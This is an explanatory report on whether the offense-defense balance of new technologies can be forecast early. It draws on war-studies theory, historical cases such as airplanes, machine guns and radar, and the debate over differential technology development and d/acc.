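# Can Anyone Reliably Judge in Advance Whether a Technology Favors Defense?

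## What it means for a technology to favor defense

Many technologies help both people who want to do harm and people who want to prevent it. Some writers on technology policy, especially those who worry about artificial intelligence and biology, therefore propose putting money and talent into technologies that favor defenders and going slower on those that favor attackers. This strategy only works if someone can tell the two apart early, when a funder or government is deciding whether to speed up a technology that hardly anyone has used yet.

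A hospital can use software that finds security flaws to patch its own systems, and a criminal can use the same software to break into them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives tools of this kind as an example of AI that may strengthen both sides, and it leaves policymakers, investors and researchers to weigh whether such tools make the world safer on net. A government deciding this year whether to fund a better tool needs an answer in time for that decision.

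### The cost ratio

Scholars of war use the term "offense-defense balance" for how costly it is to attack successfully compared with how costly it is to prevent that attack. In 1998 the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined it as a ratio, the cost of the forces an attacker needs to capture a piece of territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces.

Suppose a country spends $10 million guarding a province, and its neighbor would need to spend $30 million to take it. The ratio of attack cost to defense cost is 3. If the country spends part of the same $10 million on a new kind of mine, and this raises the neighbor's cost to $50 million, the ratio rises to 5, so the mine favors defense. If instead the neighbor acquires better bridging equipment and can take the province for $15 million, the ratio drops to 1.5. The bridging equipment favors offense, even though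 attacking still costs more than defending.

That last case is the usual one. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1998) writes in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so when he calls a period "offense dominant" he means only that attack is easier than usual. A technology therefore favors offense or defense according to which way it pushes the ratio. Van Evera also suggests two measures that work without cost figures: the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a country with comparable resources, and the advantage in resources the aggressor would need for a given chance of success. He counts geography, military doctrine, social structure and alliances as parts of the balance alongside weapons, so a technology shifts a balance that these other factors also shape, and it may shift it differently in the mountains than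 on a plain.

A technology can also favor the defender without being obviously defensive. The Italian general Giulio Douhet worked this out for the rifle in *The Command of the Air* (1921). In his example, one soldier defends a trench behind barbed wire, and attackers must cross open ground for one minute to reach him. If both sides carry muskets that fire one shot a minute, the defender can stop one man, so two attackers are enough. If both sides carry rifles that fire 30 rounds a minute, he can stop 30, so the attack needs 31. If every soldier costs the same, the attacker must now spend 31 times as much as the defender, up from twice as much.

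Douhet's arithmetic exaggerates the defender's advantage, because it assumes that the man in the trench never misses and can't be hit. But he was right that better firearms help the defender, and he used the arithmetic to explain why attacks in the First World War were so difficult and costly. He added that before the war, military men had generally believed better firearms would help the attacker. He thought they could have avoided this mistake by thinking clearly.

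Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is about taking territory, which many modern attacks don't do. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on AI and cybersecurity, instead compares what each side has to invest to attain victory. This covers more kinds of attack, but it requires someone to define victory. A ransomware gang may be content to get into one clinic out of a thousand. The defenders may be doing well if they aim to keep the average clinic safe, but the same tools and budgets can leave them far behind if they aim to keep every clinic in the country from going down. Two people can agree on every fact about a technology and still disagree about which side it favors, because they have different attacks in mind.

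### Arrival, effect and balance

Three sorts of forecast get mixed up in arguments about new technology:

- An arrival forecast is about whether a technology will exist or work by a given date.
- An effect forecast is about what the technology will do to society or security once people use it.
- A balance forecast is about whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

A defense-first strategy needs balance forecasts, but most of the predictions people remember as good or bad are about arrival or effect. Paul Crabtree, a retired US government analyst, checked the dozens of predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* and found about 80 percent of them at least partly right, according to The Wilson Quarterly. The correct predictions in the magazine's account include the splitting of the atom (arrival) and the urban sprawl from Boston to Washington (effect). The overall success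 rate therefore can't show whether Wells, or anyone, was good at predicting who would come out ahead in a fight.

People who knew a great deal about the airplane publicly made all three kinds of forecast, which shows how widely the three can differ.

Octave Chanute, an American engineer who had built and tested gliders, spoke to a scientific meeting on December 30, 1903, thirteen days after the Wright brothers' first powered flight. In the text that The Popular Science Monthly (1904) printed, he accepted that the machine had flown and correctly predicted that faster ones would follow. He was less accurate about their effects. He rightly expected the first use to be military, for looking over battlefields, but he also said that airplanes were "not to be thought of as commercial carriers" and could not lift heavy loads such as a store of explosives. He reasoned that doubling every dimension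 of an airplane multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. That is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, and engines became so much lighter and stronger that the extra speed made up for the extra weight. Chanute had noticed that speed would help, but he thought it wouldn't help enough.

The inventors had similar trouble. Wilbur Wright said in 1909 that no airship would ever fly from New York to Paris, because no known motor could run for the four days he thought it would take. Charles Lindbergh flew the route in 1927 in about a day and a half. But Wilbur also said in the same newspaper piece that the eventual use of the airship was "probably what we can least predict".

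The Wright brothers tended to think the airplane would favor defense. In a letter of June 1917, which appears in Smithsonian Education's *The Wrights Write Home*, Orville recalled that he and Wilbur had expected their invention to make further wars "practically impossible". They thought governments would see that they could no longer win by surprise attack, and that no country would start a war with an equal if it could only win by wearing the other side out. Orville wrote this fourteen years later, so it is weak evidence of what they thought in 1903, though he mentioned that a French peace society had given them medals for the same reason. Oddly, the mechanism worked. Orville observed in 1917 that both armies now knew exactly what the other was doing and that neither could win, but the war had started anyway and was in its third year.

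Four years later Douhet came to the opposite conclusion about the same machine. He wrote that nothing anyone could do on the ground could interfere with a plane in flight, and that even the strongest army in the Alps and the strongest navy at sea would be no effective defense against an enemy set on bombing Italian cities. In the same chapter, he criticizes the generals for misjudging the rifle. By the early 1930s politicians were repeating the idea about bombers. Stanley Baldwin, a past and future British prime minister, told the House of Commons in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through", the line that gives Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008) its title. The longer passage in the Lexington Institute's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* includes his policy conclusion, "The only defence is in offence".

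Much of the disagreement arose because Orville Wright was thinking of airplanes that scout and Douhet of airplanes that bomb. But Douhet and Baldwin were also wrong, or at least much too sure, about bombers. In *The Battle Re-Thought*, a collection of talks from the Royal Air Force Historical Society, the writer Derek Wood describes how British officials set out from 1936 to build an air defense that could stop daylight raids or inflict losses too heavy for them to continue. He calls this a "very, very radical approach" for its time. It relied on radar, which British scientists first demonstrated in 1935, three years after Baldwin's speech. In the summer of 1940, the system inflicted such heavy losses in daylight that the Germans turned to bombing by night, when for some months the bombers mostly did get through. Nobody in 1921 or 1932 had distinguished between day and night bombing in this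 way.

British officials also forecast the effects of bombing, and their forecasts were wrong in a different way. One estimate was that sixty days of air attack would kill 600,000 people. *The expected holocaust*, a post on the air-power history blog Airminded, traces it to the government's Committee of Imperial Defence in 1937. *Arithmetic of Stress*, a chapter in Britain's official history of the war, puts the number of civilians killed in the entire war at about 60,000, over the 2,019 days between the first bomb and the last. Part of the gap arose because Germany dropped fewer bombs than planners feared, but more of it arose because planners overestimated the harm per bomb. They assumed that each ton of explosive would kill or injure 50 to 72 people, a rate they took mainly from a handful of raids on London in 1917 and 1918. The actual rate in London and other large cities in 1940 and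 1941 was between 15 and 20.

Yet the planners underestimated how many homes a ton of bombs would damage, and the bombing drove 35 people out of their homes for every civilian it killed. The authorities, who had prepared for mass death, were surprised by the scale of the homelessness. Even accurate forecasts of deaths and damage would not have settled whether the next pound was better spent on bombers or on fighters and radar. The government needed a balance forecast to decide that, and the popular one was wrong about whether offense or defense had the advantage.

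### Who makes such judgments, and what they are for

Technology assessment is the organized study, usually for a government or parliament, of a technology's likely effects. Governments have set up permanent offices to do this work. The best known was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which served the US Congress until Congress closed it in 1995. European counterparts include the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology in Britain, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, the Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands and the European Parliament's panel on science and technology, known as STOA. These offices mostly study how a technology might affect things such as jobs, health or privacy. They consider attackers and defenders when the subject is a weapon or a security tool.

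The offense-defense balance matters much more to differential technology development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that those that reduce risk come before those that increase it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related program called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which aims to speed up technologies that favor defense and do not concentrate power.

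These programs need only a rough ranking of projects. A foundation with $50 million to give away has to judge whether one project would help defenders more than another would, and it can do that without knowing any cost ratios. The judgment is still hard because the foundation is paying for a tool to arrive sooner. It has to work out what would happen if the tool arrived two years earlier than it otherwise would, when attackers and defenders will both have other new tools.

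### What counts as reliable

In this report, a reliable judgment about the balance between offense and defense must come from a person or method with a track record better than chance and better than simple rules. It must also come early enough to act on and be worded precisely enough to score later.

Forecasts should be compared with simple rules as well as with chance. Suppose seven out of ten new weapons turn out to favor the attacker. Someone who always answers "attacker" is right 70 percent of the time, so a panel of experts that scores 65 percent does better than a coin flip but worse than a rule that requires no expertise. Some rules are also nearly always right but useless. If Van Evera is correct that conquest is almost never easier than defense, a forecaster could predict for every new weapon that attacking will still cost more than defending, and would almost always be right without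 telling a funder anything useful. The forecast has to be about which way the ratio of those costs will move.

Douhet's account of the rifle was correct but came too late. He published it in 1921, after armies had already learned the lesson by charging machine guns. Such a judgment is useful only while a funder has yet to spend the money, or while a government can still change course without too much difficulty.

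Baldwin's sentence is too vague to judge. It was refuted the first time a fighter shot down a bomber if "always" means every bomber, but no air defense ever built could have disproved it if he only meant that some bombers will reach some cities. A testable version might be that in a war before 1945, defenders will shoot down fewer than one in twenty of the bombers on an average daylight raid. Few people who discuss the offense-defense balance are that specific, so later readers have to interpret many of the claims in the historical record before they can mark them right or wrong.

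There are three main views on whether anyone can meet this standard. The first is that people can often judge the balance in advance, because some technologies have features, visible at the design stage, that make them much more useful for protection than for harm. The second is that nobody can, because the balance depends on uses, countermeasures and choices that don't exist yet when the decision has to be made. The third is that the balance changes with how much each side invests, how skilled the users are and how much time has passed, so the same technology can help attackers at first and defenders later.

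## The view that it can often be judged in advance

The people who developed this view worried about dangerous technologies and doubted that bans would stop them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent people from developing a technology that is feasible and could make a lot of money. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a little cheating does only a little damage, but not for tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, because a single breach could kill everyone.

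Bostrom thought people have more control over how fast and in what order technologies arrive than over whether they arrive at all. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He treated developments that help attackers and defenders equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them.

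Bostrom's biological examples don't require much foresight, since a germ weapon is obviously a weapon. But he also saw a strong initial case for pursuing surveillance and information technology as vigorously as possible. He even thought getting superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) early was desirable, because it could help with the other risks. Those judgments are much harder, and AI safety researchers still argue about the last one.

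Bostrom repeated the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a 2019 version, which Wen (2024) quotes in *differential technology development*, he added that it matters who develops a technology and in what context, as well as when.

Five researchers, most of them at Oxford, developed the idea in an academic paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), and made more modest claims for it in later versions. Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues first proposed it as a principle of responsible innovation. By December 2023 they were calling it "one lens" for generating options, which would then need broader consideration. They renamed it *Risk-sensitive innovation* when they published it in a journal in 2024. In every version, they say the approach is useful only if people can anticipate or identify what technologies will do and can change when they arrive, and they find that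 both are "sometimes viable". "Sometimes" is a weaker claim than "often", so a funder needs some way to recognize the cases where both are viable.

### Three kinds of risk-reducing technology

In an online summary of the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues define three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Anders Sandberg, one of the five, gives examples in a book chapter, *Differential Technology Development*:

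- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Carbon capture equipment, for example, takes carbon dioxide out of a power plant's exhaust.
- Defensive technologies reduce the risk without modifying the risky technology. Sandberg's example is seat belts and airbags, though a vaccine against an engineered virus may be a clearer one.
- Substitute technologies provide a similar benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal plant.

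A technology can clearly belong on this list and still achieve little. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks meant to prevent unauthorized use. Sandberg notes that the military resented the locks and was slow to adopt them, and that someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

Many of these examples, such as carbon capture, involve no attacker who can adapt to the defense. A person who builds a biological weapon, by contrast, can choose a germ that existing vaccines don't stop. This makes it easier to judge that solar panels reduce risk than to forecast whether a technology will favor attackers or defenders. A good record of judging clean energy technologies in advance is therefore only weak evidence that people can do the same for weapons.

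### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The argument for the strategy has three premises:

- The order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm they do.
- People can change that order.
- People can tell early enough whether some technologies will reduce risk or increase it.

The order in which people develop technologies could matter even if they eventually develop every important one, as Bostrom suspects they will unless research stops. Sandberg imagines a world in which people developed vaccines before they began long ocean voyages. He sees no strong reason why they couldn't have, since records of smallpox inoculation in China go back to 1549 and the practice may be centuries older. He says this would have prevented the huge epidemics in the Americas. That is too confident, because Europeans would also have had to share the vaccines, but a vaccine clearly does more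 good before an epidemic than after it.

Another of his examples is less convincing. He says that if people had built space rockets before they discovered radioactivity, some might have been living away from Earth by the time nuclear weapons arrived, and humanity would have been more likely to survive a nuclear war. But rockets also deliver nuclear warheads, so the first country to build a bomb might have been able to fire it across an ocean straight away.

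Sandberg has better evidence that people can change the order. He estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program sped up the atomic bomb and the moon landing by a decade or more, though he admits that few projects get a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more useful precedent. The price of solar panels has dropped by about 20 percent each time the total volume shipped has doubled. After ten doublings, a panel costs about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰) of its original price. A government that buys panels early makes those doublings happen sooner, which lowers prices sooner for everyone.

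A useful project also needs only one funder to start. If ten foundations decide independently and each has a 70 percent chance of overlooking a good project, the chance that all ten overlook it is less than 3 percent. Sandberg counts this in the strategy's favor, but he also points out that the same logic applies to harmful projects. If each foundation has only a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will fund it. Having many funders therefore makes it more important that each can tell good projects from harmful ones.

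### When people can tell early

Sandberg admits that people have often misjudged new technologies. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. The Wright brothers hoped the airplane would do the same. In the 1960s, Soviet officials told the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to help design the stealth bomber.

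Sandberg concludes that such judgments are "frequently unreliable", but that this "does not mean it cannot be done". He thinks it is fairly obvious that solar power is good on the whole and that a new, long-lived environmental poison is bad. For less obvious cases, he suggests people can judge better when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, when progress is incremental, when it spreads slowly or under control, and when its effects are direct.

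Nuclear weapons are his main example of a defining feature. Fissioning a kilogram of uranium releases roughly 20 million times as much energy as exploding a kilogram of TNT. Long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, people who knew the physics could therefore tell that it would be far more destructive than a conventional one. But that effect forecast leaves open whether the bomb helps attackers or defenders. Many scholars of war have argued that it helps defenders, because invading a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons is dangerous.

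The feature also has to be visible when the funder is deciding. *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*, a book chapter on the risks of biotechnology, gives metallurgy as a counterexample. Nobody could have built nuclear weapons without it, but the scientists who studied metals probably didn't suspect where their work would lead.

A weapon with only one purpose is easier to judge in advance. In 1995 countries agreed to ban laser weapons meant to blind people, before anyone had used one on a battlefield. The Red Cross said this was the first such ban since the one on exploding bullets in 1868. The diplomats objected to the weapon's purpose, so they didn't need to forecast whether it would favor offense or defense. Sandberg adds that few countries seem to want such lasers, so it is hard to know how much difference the ban made.

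Research that makes dangerous germs more transmissible is a harder case. The risk of an accident or misuse is obvious, because the experiment is meant to produce a germ that spreads more easily. But supporters say the results help people prepare for natural pandemics, so the obvious risk doesn't settle whether the research does more harm than good. Sandberg suggests funding vaccines that protect against the entire class of germs under study. He reasons that people often disagree about whether a technology is good, but disagree less about what would make it safer. This may be the most useful idea in the chapter, since a funder can act on it without first deciding who is right.

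When progress is incremental, forecasters can extend a trend. Sandberg expects cheaper DNA sequencing to make it almost impossible to keep one's genome private, and he says large language models will "very foreseeably" enable new scams and disinformation. Both forecasts are sensible but cover only harmful uses. Cheaper sequencing also helps health agencies find a new virus in sewage, and better language models also help email providers catch scams. The balance depends on which use grows faster, and a trend in cost or capability doesn't show that.

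When a technology spreads slowly, people have time to watch what it does. Cars spread over decades, and engineers added seat belts, crumple zones and airbags as they learned from crashes how people got hurt. This is a good way to make a technology safer, but it isn't judging in advance. In the first version of their paper, Sandbrink and colleagues say their approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, and the history of cars supports this. The chance to help late is much less reassuring for a technology that could kill millions the first time someone misuses it.

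Quantum-safe encryption is the strongest example for the view because its effect is direct. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could break most of the public-key encryption that protects internet traffic. Quantum-safe encryption replaces the part that such a computer could break, and nobody can use it to break into anything. Sandberg lists encryption in general among the technologies whose overall value people still dispute, but criminals already have encryption, and the new kind mainly preserves a protection that people rely on now.

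This is a real forecast of the balance between offense and defense, and cryptographers could make it early because they knew exactly which attack they were defending against. It could still be wrong if someone finds another way to break the new methods. A funder worried about biological weapons rarely knows the attack in such detail.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin's program also addresses who holds power. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that companies pursuing profit won't automatically find the right direction. His evidence is that people have steered technology before. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it under the Montreal Protocol. London's air is much cleaner than it was during the Great Smog of 1952. Solar panels improved because people who worried about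 climate change worked on them and funded research.

These cases show that deliberate effort can change which technologies people use. They provide little evidence about whether anyone can judge a technology in advance, because people already knew about the harm when they chose the remedy.

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) sorts defensive technologies into physical, biological, cyber and information defense. He looks for tools that are "more effective when used to build and to protect than when used to destroy", and that keep people safe even if good people aren't in charge.

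Air filtering fits this description well. In a scenario Buterin sets in 2042, filters and ventilation slow the spread of a new virus everywhere, and people use pocket testers to learn when to put on a mask. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If filtering halves that to 1.5, and masks and staying home prevent 40 percent of the remaining infections, each infected person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out. The filters work whether the virus came from an animal, a laboratory or an attacker, and an attacker gains very little from owning a filter.

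Buterin's older historical cases are about politics. He believes that democratic and decentralized societies do best where defense is easy, and cites Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia whose people long lived largely outside any state. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, explains that Switzerland's mountains made it hard for local communities to attack each other, so power stayed local. But mountains aren't a technology, and nobody had to predict which side they would favor.

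Buterin contrasts these places with medieval Europe, where castles were excellent for defense but also helped lords dominate everyone nearby. A project can therefore favor defense and still fail his test, so a funder who follows d/acc has to forecast both who will control a technology and who it will protect.

People who think this can often be judged in advance still classify some technologies differently. Bostrom wanted to develop surveillance vigorously, while Buterin treats constant surveillance as one of the dangers of central control. Buterin counts brain-computer interfaces as useful for information defense, while Sandberg lists human enhancement among the technologies whose value is unsettled or deeply contested. A funder therefore can't settle how to classify these technologies by asking one proponent.

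Investors are acting on such judgments anyway. In 2024 the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a program for companies that build defensive technology, according to the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The incubator paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000.

### Whether planners already measure the balance

Another argument for the view comes from the study of war. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann argued, against critics who said nobody could measure the balance, that military planners already make such judgments when they do net assessment, which means comparing how well opposing forces could carry out their missions against each other. Bracken (2006), in *Net Assessment*, calls it one of the principal frameworks for analyzing US national security strategy and says the Department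 of Defense has used it for many years. Skypek, in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, describes it as forward-looking.

A planner could judge a new kind of mine this way by estimating what it would cost a neighbor to take a province with and without the mine. Engineers can test the mine if it has already been built, but otherwise the planner has to guess how well it will work and how the neighbor will respond.

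Planners can make such assessments regularly and still get them wrong. In the 1930s, British officials had data from real air raids but greatly overestimated the casualties each ton of bombs would cause. Glaser and Kaufmann have a good answer to the claim that the balance is impossible to measure in principle, but finding out whether planners can forecast it would require comparing old net assessments with what happened afterward.

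### General-purpose technologies

Sandberg acknowledges that people are less likely to judge a technology correctly when it has long chains of indirect effects or is general-purpose, because such technologies are unpredictable and often have both good and bad effects. He also accepts the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to steer while people still know little about its effects.

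His conditions would support paying for better screening of DNA orders, which makes it harder for an attacker to buy the genes of a dangerous germ. They are much less helpful for judging software that finds security flaws, which is directly useful to both attackers and defenders. For AI as a whole, which is harder still to judge, Sandberg proposes speeding up safety research relative to research on making AI more capable. This avoids having to decide whether AI itself favors defense.

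Buterin says the most compelling objection to his 2023 essay was that people may not have time to build enough defenses if superintelligence is only about six years away. In that case, they would also have to slow down the dangerous work.

Buterin also gives an example of how quickly a judgment about AI can go out of date. In 2024 California legislators considered SB-1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025, Buterin thought the bill was tailored too closely to the conditions of 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a very good model for only $6 million, and developers were starting to spend more on running models and less on training them. The bill's cost threshold was meant only to pick out the most powerful models, which is easier than judging whether a model will help attackers more than defenders.

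## The view that it cannot be judged in advance

Skeptics doubt these judgments for three reasons, which they often fail to distinguish. They argue that "favors offense" has no agreed meaning, that the usual rules for classifying weapons fail when scholars check them against history, and that nobody can know a technology's effects until people are using it. Any of these could be true without the others. A forecaster can choose a definition if the only problem is that the phrase has several meanings, but that won't help if the effects are unknowable.

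### What "favors offense" means

In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), the political scientist Jack Levy complained that scholars were using "offensive/defensive balance" to mean several different things. Some meant how easily an attacker can conquer territory. Some meant the characteristics of weapons, such as whether they help an army move and strike. Others meant the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defender, or the incentive to strike first.

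A long-range nuclear missile changes sides depending on which of these definitions someone uses:

| What "favors offense" means | Which side the missile favors |
|---|---|
| Territory becomes easier to conquer | Defense, because invading a country that can retaliate is so dangerous |
| The weapon is suited to attacking | Offense, because it can destroy a city on another continent |
| Attackers need fewer resources to get through | Offense, if shooting down a missile costs more than building one |
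| Striking first pays | Either, depending on whether a surprise attack could destroy the missiles |

Whether nuclear weapons favor defense depends on choices people make after the weapons exist. Fearon (1997) notes in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* that they favor defense if a country keeps them where they can survive a first strike, but would favor offense if the country loaded them onto bombers crowded together on exposed airfields.

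The definition also affects whether well-known claims about the balance are true. Many scholars believe that wars are more common when attacking is easy. If "easy" means that striking first is advantageous, this amounts to little more than the claim that countries strike first when they have a reason to.

Van Evera tested the claim against European history and found that it held up well, but he counts diplomacy as part of the balance. If Britain is likely to help whichever country is attacked, he treats that as favoring defense. Fearon objects that this comes very close to saying that war is less likely when countries act to avoid it. He adds that Van Evera's account of Europe after 1815 rests almost entirely on diplomacy.

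Fearon instead judges the balance by how wars are fought. If evenly matched countries fight long wars of attrition, defense has the advantage, and if their wars are short and end in decisive battles, offense does. By this measure, defense was stronger from 1648 to 1789, when European wars were frequent and costly, and offense was stronger from 1815 to 1914, an unusually peaceful century. The claim that an offensive advantage makes war more likely then looks false. Fearon suggests that such an advantage makes war riskier for rulers, who may lose their capital and their power instead of a border province. Van Evera finds the logic sound but says history offers very few examples of leaders who reasoned this way.

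The two men reach opposite conclusions about much of the same history, largely because they define the balance differently. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, sympathizes with the theory and finds many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, but even he proposes that scholars stop trying to agree on a single definition. That seems right, and a funder can manage without one. For example, a foundation that wants fewer hospitals to lose their computers to ransomware can ask whether a tool will bring that about.

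Even after choosing a definition, it is easy to misjudge a technology, as Fearon illustrates with tanks. Diplomats at Geneva argued in 1932 about whether tanks were offensive. Scholars later believed that tanks gave offense the advantage in the 1930s, though few military leaders outside Germany noticed at the time. Yet scholars also believed that defenders had the advantage in Cold War Europe, where both armies had many tanks.

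Fearon resolves this by measuring the balance between offense and defense as how well a country expects to do if it attacks, minus how well it expects to do if its enemy attacks. Suppose that, on some scale, Germany scores 2 for attacking and 5 for defending before it learns to use tanks, and 6 and 9 afterward. Germany is now much stronger, but the difference is still −3, so the balance between offense and defense hasn't changed. The balance of power has changed, because Germany learned faster than its neighbors.

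A forecaster has to say whether the forecast assumes that everyone uses the technology as well as possible or allows for how people will actually use it. A forecast for 1940 that assumed the best use of tanks could have been correct about the technology and still been no help to France. To forecast actual use, a forecaster must also predict who will learn to use the technology first, which engineers can't determine from its design.

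### Lieber's four cases

Many scholars have classified military technology by a simple rule that mobility helps attackers, who have to travel, and firepower helps defenders, who have to stop them. If this rule worked, it would be very useful for prediction, because engineers can usually tell early on whether an invention will improve mobility or firepower.

In *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), the political scientist Keir Lieber tested the theory on four major developments since 1850: railroads, the revolution in small arms and artillery, tanks, and nuclear weapons. He extended the argument in *War and the Engineers* (2008). The theory predicts that technologies that increase mobility, such as railroads and tanks, help attackers and make war more likely, while those that increase firepower, such as better guns and nuclear weapons, help defenders and make war less likely.

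Lieber finds that attackers and defenders both need mobility. Blagden (2021) explains in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that an attacker needs it to concentrate forces and exploit a breakthrough, while a defender needs it to rush troops to a threatened point and counterattack. Railroads helped Prussia gather its armies quickly against France in 1870, but they also helped France move troops to stop the German advance on Paris in 1914, when the Germans were marching away from their own railheads.

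Firepower similarly helps defenders slow an advance until help arrives and helps attackers break through before it does. According to a review of Lieber's book by Coletta, a political scientist at the US Air Force Academy, Lieber found in his two firepower cases that troops could overcome better guns by taking cover and that governments could get around nuclear deterrence through brinkmanship. Brinkmanship means deliberately raising the risk of war to make an opponent back down.

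Lieber also argues that technology didn't drive leaders' decisions to go to war. He concludes that in Prussia's wars of 1864 to 1871, and again in 1914 and 1939, the German government attacked because it wanted more power and believed it could win, and then used whatever weapons it had. The 1914 case matters most here because it is the standard example of people misjudging the balance. German generals loudly praised the offensive, and many historians think they failed to see what machine guns and artillery would do to attacking armies. In *The New History of World War I*, Lieber uses newer evidence to argue that German leaders understood modern war and expected a long and bloody one. If he is right, 1914 is weaker evidence that experts can't judge the balance, and it gives more reason to think that judging it correctly doesn't prevent war.

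Coletta objects that Lieber separates equipment from military doctrine, while Van Evera, whom Lieber mainly criticizes, deliberately keeps them together. Lieber also assumes that powerful armies quickly work out the best use of a new weapon. Coletta contrasts this with a detailed history of the German army's years of reorganization and experiment between the wars, which make its success in 1940 look much less sudden. Lieber prefers to explain wars by the balance of power, but Coletta says that may be just as hard to measure.

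The nuclear case is probably Lieber's weakest. Fearon criticizes the standard theory, but he counts the peace between major powers since 1945 as evidence for it. The evidence is only a correlation, but it fits the theory's prediction better than Lieber's view that technology hardly matters.

Blagden thinks it would be absurd to deny that the difficulty of attacking affects whether countries attack. In 1940 the German army conquered France with relative ease but couldn't cross the English Channel, though it had the same tanks in both cases. Blagden takes this to show that the balance between offense and defense is real, but that asking which side a technology favors is meaningless without knowing where people will use it and how skilled they are. He observes that thermal cameras might have made Vietnam's jungles less of an obstacle to the American army, but might help less in a battle on the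 open ocean.

Blagden's argument is hardly more encouraging for forecasters than Lieber's conclusion. Lieber accepts that technology "can occasionally favor offense or defense", and he mainly argues against the idea that this causes wars. His four cases of land warfare show that an attractive rule for judging the balance is unreliable, but they can't show that every such judgment will fail. A forecaster who follows Blagden has to replace that rule with detailed knowledge of places and armies that may not exist yet.

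Lieber's own theory, technological opportunism, also raises a problem for anyone funding defense. He argues that governments will use even defensive technology for attack if they can, since a fortress that needs fewer guards frees soldiers to invade somewhere else. A government whose power grid is safe from hackers can likewise attack other countries' grids with less fear of retaliation. The fortress and the secure grid still protect people, but a forecaster who considers only their benefit to the owner will miss part of their effect on everyone else.

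### The Collingridge dilemma

The argument about knowledge is broader, because it applies to any technology and doesn't depend on how anyone defines the balance. The British scholar David Collingridge set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It has four premises:

1. While a technology is new, people can change or stop it cheaply, because few have bought it and little else depends on it.
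2. While a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to tell whether or how to change it.
3. People learn what a technology does by using it widely.
4. Once people use a technology widely, changing it is slow and expensive, because companies, habits and other technologies have grown up around it.

It follows that people never know a technology's effects well while it is still easy to control. Collingridge's example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Dust was a real problem, and people solved it. The commission had little chance of foreseeing what cars would do to cities, and by the time anyone could see it, cities had been rebuilt around cars.

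Technical knowledge may be little help in predicting a weapon's effects. Hiram Maxim knew as much about his machine gun as anyone when he said it would make war impossible, and he was wrong. His prediction depended on how governments would respond to a deadlier weapon, which he could not have learned from the gun's mechanism.

It was also hard to foresee whether the machine gun would help attackers or defenders. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army invading Sudan used Maxim guns, rifles and artillery to kill more than 10,000 Sudanese, and lost about 50 soldiers. The Sudanese were defending their country, but they charged the invaders' line, so the guns helped an invader that was standing still. In the First World War, machine guns helped the French stop the German army, then helped the Germans hold the part of France they had taken. Like Douhet's rifles, the machine gun favored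 troops who stayed put. An engineer might have predicted that in 1884, but could not have worked out from it whether conquest would become easier.

The Soviet censors who let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his book on radar made another kind of error. Ufimtsev had worked out how radar waves scatter from the edges of an object. In the early 1960s, his equations were hard to apply to an entire aircraft, and an aircraft shaped to avoid radar would have been very hard to fly. By the mid-1970s, American engineers had computers that could do the calculations and others that could keep an unstable aircraft in the air. To see that the equations would help attackers get past air defenses, the censors would have had to foresee progress in computing, which was outside their field and which the book did not cover.

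Ufimtsev's case closely fits the dilemma. The Soviet Union could easily have kept his work secret when the censors had the manuscript. By the time the value of the work was obvious, American engineers had already read it, and it was too late to keep it from them.

Such stories are still poor evidence of how often people misjudge technology, because historians remember the spectacular mistakes. If the censors had passed 1,000 technical works as having no military value and been wrong about one, they would have been right 99.9 percent of the time but still failed in the case that mattered most. Nobody seems to have counted such mistakes, so Ufimtsev's book shows that experts can miss something important, but not that they usually do.

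The dilemma's second premise is also too strong if it means that nobody ever knows enough. Cryptographers knew what quantum-safe encryption would protect against long before anyone needed it, and Sandberg's conditions are meant to identify when such early knowledge is possible. The fourth premise has exceptions too, since governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals after industry had come to depend on them.

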